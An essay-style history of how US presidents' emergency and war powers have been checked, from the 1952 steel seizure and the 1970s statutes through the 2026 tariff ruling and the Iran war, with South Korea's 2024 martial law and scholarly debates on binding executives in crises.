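In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power. Between 1973 and 1977 Congress passed three laws on wars and emergencies that presidents begin without its approval. These laws let simple majorities in both chambers end what a president had started, but since a 1983 Supreme Court decision Congress has usually needed two thirds of each chamber. Wars and declared emergencies are mostly public, so members of Congress know far more about them than they knew about the atomic bomb or warrantless wiretapping, but they have had difficulty stopping them.

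### The steel seizure

In April 1952 the steelworkers' union was about to strike. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea, so he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the steel mills. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize factories in labour disputes, and had instead let them ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. Truman chose not to ask for a delay. He reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to act, but Congress neither approved nor stopped it. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

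Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that Truman needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Judges have since relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power rises and falls with the attitude of Congress. The lawyer Scott Anderson sets out Jackson's three categories in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026):

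- When Congress has authorised an act, openly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and silence from Congress may in practice invite him to go ahead.
- When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

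Jackson held that the president's power was at its "lowest ebb" in the steel seizure, because Congress had chosen other ways to deal with strikes. He also refused to recognise an unwritten emergency power of the kind Locke had defended. He thought the framers had suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who wrote the *Reynolds* decision on state secrets a year later, argued in dissent that a president could act to prevent a disaster until Congress decided what to do.

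The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer gave judges a way to assess a president's actions when Congress had already opposed him, but it gave Congress no new way to stop him. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his concurrence that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

### The laws of 1973, 1976 and 1977

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973, over President Richard Nixon's veto. Nixon had bombed Cambodia for years, at first in secret. Under the law, a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must then end their use within 60 days unless Congress approves it, though he can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Section 5(c) also lets Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent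 resolution, a measure that passes both chambers but does not go to the president. Members can force votes on such resolutions even if their leaders object.

Under the 60-day clock, silence from Congress counts as refusal. The clock is weak because the law does not define "hostilities". In 2011 President Barack Obama's administration kept bombing Libya past the deadline, arguing that air strikes with little risk to Americans were not hostilities. Government lawyers were working around the law much earlier. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Antonin Scalia, then at the Justice Department, advised in April 1975 that President Gerald Ford could send troops to evacuate people from South Vietnam, though Scalia acknowledged that one section of the law "would clearly prevent" this.

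The National Emergencies Act of 1976 followed a Senate inquiry that Frank Church co-chaired before he investigated the intelligence agencies. The inquiry found that the country had been in a declared emergency continuously since 1933. Four emergencies were still in effect, including the one Truman declared in 1950 over Korea, and they let presidents use powers in about 470 special laws.

Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes how the National Emergencies Act works. To declare an emergency, the president sends Congress a proclamation, publishes it and specifies which laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice that it continues. The act does not define an emergency or require the president to prove that one exists. It also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end each emergency,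 but Congress ignored this duty for more than forty years. As first passed, the act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law presidents most often use after declaring an emergency. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Once the president has declared an emergency over such a threat, he can freeze property and block transactions. He should consult Congress beforehand where possible and must report to it afterwards. IEEPA sets no time limit of its own, so its powers last as long as the emergency does.

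### How *Chadha* reversed the default

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court ruled, seven to two, that the House of Representatives could not use a legislative veto to deport a man whom an immigration judge had allowed to stay in the United States. Legislative vetoes let Congress cancel an executive action without the president's signature. The House had used one in 1975 against Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa. The Court held that a measure that changes anyone's legal rights or duties must pass both chambers and go to the president, who may veto it. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress had put legislative vetoes into nearly 200 statutory provisions.

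The ruling has a sound basis in the Constitution's text, which requires legislation to go to the president. But Congress had handed over many powers on the understanding that it could take them back by majority vote, and the ruling let presidents keep those powers without that condition. In 1985 Congress rewrote the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. It left section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution in place. According to Anderson, most lawyers believe that section is invalid too, although no court has decided the question.

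A veto changes the number of votes that Congress needs. If every member votes, the figures are:

| | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| To end an emergency before 1983 | 218 | 51 |
| To end an emergency over a veto | 290 | 67 |
| To keep an emergency alive after a veto | 146 | 34 |

Before 1983, a president could keep an emergency in force if he had enough support in at least one chamber to prevent a majority from voting to end it. Now he needs just over a third of one chamber, either 34 senators or 146 representatives, however the other chamber votes.

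President Donald Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border and got $1.375 billion. On 15 February 2019 he declared an emergency so that he could also use military construction money. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) describes this as a way around a Congress that had repeatedly refused him the funds. The House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, for a resolution to end the emergency. Trump vetoed it, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the required two thirds of those voting.

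That autumn, both chambers passed another resolution to end the emergency. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override fell seven votes short of the required two-thirds. Majorities in both chambers had rejected the emergency twice in one year without ending it. President Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office in 2021.

Congress can still end a national emergency when the president does not veto the measure. In April 2023, it ended the COVID-19 emergency by law, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. Biden opposed the measure but signed it, a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

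### Emergencies in force

The United States had 48 national emergencies in force in March 2026, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on 14 November 1979, when he froze Iranian government property after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force more than 45 years later. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, had listed 91 declarations by June 2026 in its *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them, but the list shows that this rule has had little practical effect. Another Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed in 2018 but continued as before when the White House renewed it two months late.

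The number of emergencies exaggerates the problem in one respect, because most of them support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and these sanctions often have wide support in Congress. But a declaration can also give the president much broader powers. The Brennan Center's guide to emergency powers counts more than 130 that become available when a president declares a national emergency. Some are trivial, such as waiving rules on dumping rubbish at sea, but others let the president close radio stations or call up reserve troops.

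Trump declared eleven emergencies between January 2025 and January 2026, by the Brennan Center's count. Earlier presidents averaged about seven per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review. He declared three on his first day back in office, over energy, drug cartels and the southern border. Five more, over drugs, trade deficits and Brazil, supported tariffs. The others concern the International Criminal Court, Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba.

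The energy emergency least resembles what most people would call an emergency. Trump declared it because, he said, the country produced too little energy. In January 2026 he extended it for another year without further explanation, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Lawfare also found that he was issuing emergency orders outside IEEPA at nearly the rate of the pandemic peak, without a comparable crisis. The declaration was public and Congress could debate it, but the National Emergencies Act gave members no way to make the president produce evidence.

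Some emergency powers are secret. Since the Eisenhower administration, officials have prepared presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders ready for a president's signature and were first written for use after a nuclear attack. No president has published one, and there is no sign that any congressional committee has read them. References in other government papers show that early drafts provided for censorship, martial law and the detention of people whom officials considered dangerous. Several dozen documents probably exist today, but nobody outside the executive branch knows what powers they include.

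Preparing orders in advance makes sense, since nobody would have time to write them carefully after a nuclear attack, but that doesn't justify keeping them from a cleared committee in peacetime. Like John Yoo's opinion on wiretapping, an order that few lawyers have seen may rest on a weak argument that nobody has challenged. In March 2020 Trump told reporters that he had the right to do "a lot of things that people don't even know about". Bills that would require presidents to give Congress the documents have not become law.

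### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. The National Emergencies Act gives a congressional committee fifteen calendar days to report a resolution that would end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward this deadline for certain tariff emergencies. In October the Senate passed resolutions to end three of the tariff emergencies, but the House took up none of them before the end of the year.

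Importers challenged the tariffs in court instead, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had based the tariffs on emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs, so the decision upheld a lower court's ruling against two sets of them. Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented.

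The government had already collected more than $130 billion. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes that the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours of the ruling, under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps tariffs at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them, whereas the power Trump had used before the ruling had almost no limits.

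The ruling was still narrow. The justices decided what IEEPA allows a president to do in an emergency, but not whether trade deficits are one. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency in March, a month after losing. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* warns that a president might still use IEEPA for embargoes or quotas. But the case shows that judges will enforce limits on emergency powers when the dispute concerns the wording of a statute and the people suing have lost money. The steel companies had been in the same position in 1952.

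### War powers and Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the 60-day deadline fell on 1 May, according to CBS News. A ceasefire began in early April. On 30 April the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", and the next day the administration notified Congress that hostilities had "terminated". The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what* pointed out that attacks continued and the Navy was still blockading Iranian ports.

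A group of senators called the May notice false and asked the Justice Department to publish the legal opinion behind the notice, along with any opinion that justified the war (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026). Their request shows that even a public war can rest on secret legal reasoning. Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* reports one analyst's attempt to reconstruct the administration's argument, which may have been that a blockade rests on the threat of force and so falls short of hostilities. He found this unconvincing because the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war in the 1860s.

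Members of Congress used both kinds of resolution. A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but Trump could veto it. A concurrent resolution avoided the veto but probably could not bind him after *Chadha*. The main votes with known tallies were:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Measure | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Senate | Bringing a joint resolution out of committee | Passed, 50–47 |
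| 3 June | House | Concurrent Resolution 86 | Passed, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | Concurrent Resolution 86 | Passed, 50–48 |
| 15 September | House | Concurrent Resolution 93 | Passed, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent Resolution 89 | Failed, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Concurrent Resolution 93 | Failed, 48–51 |

The June vote was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution to end a war under the 1973 law. It succeeded because several Republicans were absent, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, insisted the resolution was binding. The White House considered the 1973 law unconstitutional, and Trump did not withdraw the forces. He later declared the ceasefire over, restored the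 blockade and resumed bombing, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*.

On 10 July the administration notified Congress of what it called new hostilities, which on its reading started another 60 days. POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* found that this contradicted a State Department memorandum from April, which had treated the fighting with Iran as a single conflict, "ongoing" since at least June 2025 despite months of relative calm. Even the second 60 days would have ended on 8 September, and the war was still going on in early December.

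The administration's supporters argued instead that the war was defensive. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana called it "a war of necessity" and warned that Iran could choke off much of the world's energy supply, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). Representative Brian Mast cited decades of Iranian attacks on Americans, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026). If they were right, even a binding resolution might have changed little, because *H. Con. Res. 86* (2026) allowed forces to stay where necessary to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack. But an exception for imminent attack is a weak basis for a war that has lasted nine months.

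The June resolution may still matter in court. Anderson points out that the executive branch claims the power to start wars alone partly because Congress did not object for two centuries. A majority vote against a war in both chambers undermines that claim. In Jackson's terms, the resolution also moved Trump out of the zone of twilight and towards the lowest ebb. Just Security argues that he was already at the lowest ebb because he had ignored the 60-day limit. This argument is stronger because Congress enacted the limit by statute over a veto, and the limit does not depend on section 5(c).

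Judges have usually declined to decide such disputes, dismissing suits by members of Congress over Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011. Some have suggested that they might intervene in a "constitutional impasse", and a vote by both chambers is good evidence of one. *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* (Gardenswartz, 2026) reports that the political arm of the National Iranian American Council sued Trump on 24 September. No ruling had appeared by early December. The group must first show that it has a right to sue, which is harder for opponents of a war than for a company whose mill the government has taken.

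Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026 after campaigning against the war, so voters did impose a penalty, but it was slow and indirect. By then the war had taken at least $47 billion and 23 American lives, according to Senator Tammy Baldwin. The new members take office only in January, and Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, notes that Democrats will still be far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

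Congress can still limit a war by cutting off its funds, as it did in 1973 to force Nixon to stop bombing Cambodia. On 5 December 2026 negotiators were discussing a similar ban on funding offensive operations against Iran, which Democrats wanted to attach to a bill that would keep the government open after 11 December. ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran* (2026) reported that some Republicans were sympathetic. The proposal would allow defensive operations, but the administration would have to tell Congress about each within three days. Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that he needed for other reasons. But he has repeatedly called the war defensive, so even Democrats accepted that his administration might try to get round the ban.

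### Emergencies that end by themselves

The leading reform proposal, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would let Congress end an emergency without facing a veto, as it could before *Chadha*. Under the bill, which members have introduced in several versions since 2019, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it, and the president would need another vote to renew it each year. A majority in either chamber could therefore end an emergency by refusing to approve it. The 2019 border emergency would have ended in mid-March, because the House had already voted against it.

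The idea resembles the confirming vote that Rossiter proposed in 1948. It has supporters across the political spectrum, including the American Civil Liberties Union on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. The equivalent proposals for war would shorten the 60-day clock to 20 days and cut off funding automatically at the deadline. Officials who kept spending after that would also break the law against spending money that Congress has not provided.

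Opponents worry that Congress might let emergency powers lapse during a genuine emergency because of an unrelated quarrel, or because an attack or epidemic prevented it from meeting. Thirty days is long enough to make this unlikely. Congress declared war the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and authorised force three days after September 11, 2001. Short military operations would also be largely unaffected. Just Security cites a review of nearly 40 reports to Congress about defensive actions, rescues and similar operations, which found that 30 of the operations were over within two days.

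Sanctions are a more practical difficulty, because Congress would have to vote on dozens of them every year, and a foreign government could hope to escape sanctions if Congress missed a deadline. Early versions of the ARTICLE ONE Act therefore exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA. But that exemption would also have covered the tariff emergencies of 2025. A better rule might exempt sanctions on named foreign people and governments while requiring a vote on measures that affect the whole economy.

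Votes can also become routine. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years. Regular votes make members take responsibility for an emergency, but they do not guarantee that anyone will examine whether it is needed.

The war with Iran raises the most serious doubt about automatic limits, because the War Powers Resolution already has an automatic deadline. The administration avoided it by redefining when hostilities had ended and begun again. An automatic limit on emergencies would be harder to avoid in some cases, since people affected by an expired order could sue. It would do less to restrain a president who relied on his own constitutional powers instead of a declared emergency. Any reform must also become law, which requires either a president willing to give up power or a two-thirds vote in each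 chamber to override a veto.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly end martial law, and the president has no veto. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers flew to the Assembly building by helicopter.

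Members climbed over fences to get past the police. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, a majority of the 300 members. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's own party. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

Under the American rule for emergencies, Yoon could have vetoed the resolution, and 101 members could then have kept martial law in force; his party had 108. The Korean rule worked partly because the declaration was public, so members knew immediately what they had to vote against. It also depended on members reaching the chamber before soldiers could clear it, and on the soldiers' reluctance to use force against civilians.

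The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

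## 2001 onward: can an executive be bound in an emergency?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American legal scholars again debated whether law can restrain a government in a crisis. Some thought that it cannot, and that voters and public opinion have to restrain the government instead. Others proposed stricter emergency rules, or wanted officials who break the law to admit it and ask for approval afterwards. Still others argued that an emergency never justifies departing from the law. Scholars also disagreed about who, if anyone, had restrained American presidents after 2001. Researchers compared what happened in dozens of countries that declared emergencies.

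### Politics instead of law

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule compared the American responses to the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Both times Congress gave the executive large new powers, and Posner and Vermeule concluded that politics had shaped the outcome and legal limits had played little part. They took this view of lawmaking from Carl Schmitt and developed it in their book *The Executive Unbound*.

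Posner and Vermeule argue that legislators cannot foresee the next crisis, so they cannot write useful rules for it. When it comes, only the executive has the information and speed to respond. Congress therefore delegates, and judges, who know less and do not want to be blamed for a disaster, mostly defer. But a president still needs public support. If people suspect him of exploiting the crisis, he will struggle to get anything done, so he has reason to restrain himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or inviting an outside inquiry. According to a review in Law & Liberty, Posner and Vermeule consider the War Powers Resolution a dead letter and think general administrative law has survived only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it needs to.

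The events of 2008 only partly support Posner and Vermeule. The Treasury first asked for $700 billion in a draft of about three pages that barred courts from reviewing its decisions. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012), a review of their book, opens with the White House talks of 25 September, where the administration sought a deal. Congress added an inspector general, an oversight panel and some judicial review. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and passed an amended version four days later. The Treasury waited during a financial panic because it could not legally spend the money without a vote. In December, however, the Senate blocked a rescue of the car makers, and the administration lent them money from the fund meant for banks anyway.

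Law and politics are also hard to separate. President George W. Bush changed his surveillance programme in 2004 under political pressure from senior officials, who threatened to resign because they thought part of it was illegal. Mortenson, in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, observes that many legal rules work only through what most people would call voluntary compliance. A president may therefore obey a rule even if nobody can force him to.

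The political side of Posner and Vermeule's argument is easier to challenge. Bradley and Morrison (2013), in *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, note growing doubt that the familiar political checks on presidents work reliably either. Bush could not lose public trust over warrantless wiretapping until newspapers revealed it in December 2005, thirteen months after his re-election. The Iran war of 2026 was public, and both chambers of Congress and then the voters turned against it, but it was still going on in December. If concern for reputation restrains presidents this slowly, the public has little protection when the law does not bind the executive.

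### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) accepted that governments will take extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, and tried to design rules that would make them give the powers back. He thought such an attack causes panic but, unlike an invasion, does not threaten the state's survival. The government needs to reassure the public and prevent a second attack, mainly through the power to detain suspects without the usual evidence. He argued that this power should end because the panic fades. Without such a limit, he expected each attack to produce harsher laws, and he thought four or five attacks in fifty years could devastate civil liberties.

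Under his scheme the executive could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet and consider the matter. Each later renewal would need a larger majority. If Congress applied his percentages to the full membership of each chamber, the numbers would be:

| Period | Approval needed | House (435) | Senate (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None | – | – |
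| Next two or three months | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 261 | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 305 | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 348 | 80 |

After about seven months, 21 senators could therefore end an emergency by voting against it, whereas under current American law 34 senators can keep one in force by refusing to override a veto.

Ackerman expected the rising threshold to change behaviour from the start. A president who knows he will need opposition votes in a few months has a reason to use his powers carefully now. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first and against it later, citing their earlier support. Ackerman also anticipated that a government might let an emergency lapse and declare a new one, so the new declaration would need the same large majority as the last renewal. That requirement would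 fall only in steps over the following months. The War Powers Resolution has no such rule, which helped the Trump administration claim a new 60-day period in July 2026.

Legislators also need information to vote sensibly, so Ackerman would give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The government would have to give these committees all its documents immediately, and the committees would decide what to share with other legislators and the public. In the United States, the opposition would be the party that did not hold the presidency. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who objected on his own to the wiretapping in 2003, would have been part of a committee majority.

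*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) attacked the fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of danger. A separate set of rules for emergencies may make it easier for a government to say that the ordinary ones no longer apply. The French emergency of 2015–2017 raises a more practical doubt about whether requiring a supermajority to extend an emergency would restrain a government. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and the fourth, just after the attack in Nice in July 2016, by 489 to 26. Both votes would have met an 80 per cent threshold. Ackerman had conceded that repeated attacks might sustain majorities of this size, but a minority most needs protection under those same conditions.

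In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's coalition held about two thirds of the seats in parliament for most of the period after 2010. That would have been enough for Ackerman's 60 per cent stage but not for his 70 per cent stage. It was also enough to amend the constitution, and the government rewrote the emergency provisions several times, so it could have removed the thresholds. A government can also be tempted to skip strict rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 as unlawful. Declarations were more often unlawful where the constitution required a second chamber to approve them.

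Constitutions have moved some way towards Ackerman's idea. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their book, that about 19 per cent of constitutions in 1979 set a time limit on emergencies and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017 the figure was 36 per cent. But the share of emergency provisions that let the head of state declare an emergency also rose, from 59 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2017. Ackerman himself thought an American constitutional amendment had no chance, and suggested that Congress adopt much of his scheme by ordinary statute.

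### Breaking the law openly

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, feared that emergency rules of any kind would spread into normal law. People get used to exceptional measures, court rulings made under pressure stay on the books, and agencies keep the structures they built for the crisis. He proposed leaving the law strict and accepting that officials may sometimes have to break it. An official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may go ahead, but must then admit it. The public or its representatives then decide whether to punish the official or approve the act, for instance by passing a law that protects the official or by declining to prosecute.

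The official has to act without knowing which it will be. Gross saw this uncertainty as an advantage because it makes breaking the law riskier for the official. He drew on John Locke's idea of prerogative and added a requirement of candour. Abraham Lincoln came close to the model in 1861. He enlarged the army without authority, then told Congress that he had acted on what seemed a public necessity, "whether strictly legal or not", and trusted it to approve. Congress ratified his military orders that August, but did not authorise him to suspend habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a judge review their detention, until 1863.

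Officials after 2001 had an easier option than admitting they had broken the law. They could rely on legal opinions in which John Yoo concluded that the administration's surveillance and interrogation methods were lawful. Congress ratified much of the surveillance in 2008, but only after a newspaper had exposed it, and without any admission that it had been illegal. Gross's model depends on officials who would rather face judgement than commission a favourable legal opinion, and such officials are probably rare.

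The people who ratify an illegal act are also often not the people it harmed. Most Americans accepted the removal of Japanese Americans from the Pacific Coast in 1942, and a vote taken in 1943 would almost certainly have approved it. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

### Legality without exceptions

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argued in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that governments in an emergency need not choose between suspending the law and breaking it. A government acts through officials who claim legal authority, and he argued that they accept its conditions by claiming it. Officials must act under public rules, give reasons to the people they affect, and let an independent body review those reasons. Courts, legislatures and agencies can invent new ways to meet these conditions when secrecy or speed makes the usual ones unworkable. One British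 example is the special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees secret evidence and argues for a suspect who cannot see it.

Dyzenhaus distinguished "black holes", where the law places no limits on officials, from "grey holes", where the law provides some review but too little to constrain them. He thought grey holes were worse, because they lend an appearance of legality to what officials would have done anyway. The American surveillance court's secret ruling that nearly every telephone call was "relevant" to terrorism looks like a grey hole, because a judge had approved the programme, but on an interpretation that nobody outside could challenge.

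Vermeule replied that American administrative law contains many such holes and that they are unavoidable. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* summarises his argument that the statute governing federal agencies has many procedural exceptions that create black holes, and that judges stretch its flexible standards in emergencies. The article itself, as its title suggests, treats the holes as a fault to repair. The two sides agree on much of the description but disagree about whether a legislature that tried harder could do better.

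A British case from December 2004 suggests that an executive can sometimes be bound in an emergency. After the 2001 attacks, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, and the government held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London. The country's highest court, then a committee of the House of Lords, ruled by eight to one that this breached human rights law. The judges mostly accepted the government's word that an emergency existed, but they asked why detention was necessary only for foreigners when some British citizens posed the same threat. This forced the government to give reasons. A few months later, Parliament replaced the scheme with milder orders that restricted suspects' movements and applied to citizens as well.

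Dyzenhaus's theory depends on judges who will ask such questions. Bjørnskov and Voigt note that he and Ackerman both acknowledged the courts' poor record in emergencies. In a typical case, *United States v. Reynolds*, the justices accepted a secrecy claim without reading the accident report.

### Who restrained presidents after 2001?

Barack Obama criticised Bush's counterterrorism policies as a candidate but kept many of them as president. The legal scholar Michael Glennon tried to explain this in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He borrowed from Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer who held that Britain had one set of institutions for show and another that governed. In Glennon's account, Congress, the courts and even the president have become largely ceremonial in security policy, and several hundred senior military, intelligence and diplomatic officials make most of the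 decisions. This can happen without a conspiracy, because officials who play down a threat may lose their careers if an attack follows, while those who exaggerate one seldom face consequences. Elected politicians rely on these officials' expertise and do not want to overrule them and then take the blame.

Jack Goldsmith, who had withdrawn some of Yoo's opinions when he ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, offered nearly the opposite explanation in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that Obama could keep Bush's policies because others had already changed them. Reporters had exposed the programmes, human rights lawyers had sued over them, inspectors general had investigated them and government lawyers had narrowed them. In 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Supreme Court gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention, and Congress passed laws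 on military trials and surveillance. So in 2009 Obama inherited revised policies that the other branches had approved.

The two accounts imply that different policies would survive a change of president. Goldsmith's account fits the survival of military trials and of the surveillance that Congress had legalised. It also fits the end of harsh interrogation, which Congress had not clearly approved and Obama banned on his second full day in office. Glennon's account fits the secret telephone records programme, which continued for years with hardly any public debate. Neither explains why Obama greatly expanded drone strikes, which drew less judicial review than detention.

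Donald Trump's second term has provided evidence against both accounts. In January 2025 he dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once without giving Congress the notice required by law. Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In* describes how he removed a member of the board that hears appeals from dismissed civil servants. Another member's term expired soon after, leaving the board unable to decide cases until October. A president who can do this does not look like a figurehead for his own security officials. The dismissals also weaken Goldsmith's account, because many of his watchdogs worked inside the executive branch and had depended on presidents choosing to leave them alone. Courts, journalists and outside lawyers were harder to remove.

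The political theorist Rahul Sagar was sceptical of formal oversight for another reason. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argued that the public cannot tell whether officials are abusing secrecy unless someone independent checks the secrets. If judges or legislators do this, they must also keep what they learn secret, so the public cannot tell whether they are doing the job well. The remaining check is for an insider to disclose the information without permission.

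Sagar was wary of leakers because nobody elected them, they may know only part of the story, and an anonymous official can leak to win a bureaucratic fight. He thought an unauthorised disclosure was justified only if it revealed an abuse of public authority on clear evidence, did not harm security disproportionately, and released no more than necessary. He also wanted leakers to identify themselves so that others could judge their motives. Edward Snowden did identify himself, and his disclosure of the telephone records programme has a good claim to meet the other conditions, but the many documents he took about foreign operations do not. Sagar's argument explains the surveillance reforms after 2001 better than any theory that relies on formal oversight. But whether leaks inform the public depends on luck. The atomic bomb project had many leaks, and the public still learned of the bomb only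 from the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Evidence from many countries

The American cases are few, and scholars on every side can find some that support their view. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) used data on sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. Both figures are relative, so if a country's risk of erosion in a given year were 2 per cent, an increase of 75 per cent would bring it to 3.5 per cent.

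To measure decline, they used ratings that V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, collected from more than 3,000 country experts. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), their plain-language account of the first version, reports 54 cases in the ratings in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They matched these with lists of declared emergencies and adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed in 86 per cent of cases.

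These figures do not show that the emergencies caused the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason than others to declare an emergency, so emergencies will be more common in countries where democracy was already likely to decline, which researchers call a selection problem. A severe crisis can also cause both the declaration and the decline. Turkey's government had been tightening control over judges and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016. It then declared an emergency, jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency clearly made this easier, but nobody can observe what the government would have done without one. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this difficulty in 2019 by comparing emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and can also make it worse.

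One way around the problem is to study natural disasters, which politicians cannot arrange. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) did this in *Emergencies*, using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the powers it gives the executive in an emergency, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They tested whether broader powers were associated with fewer deaths, after allowing for the number of people affected, the country's income and other factors.

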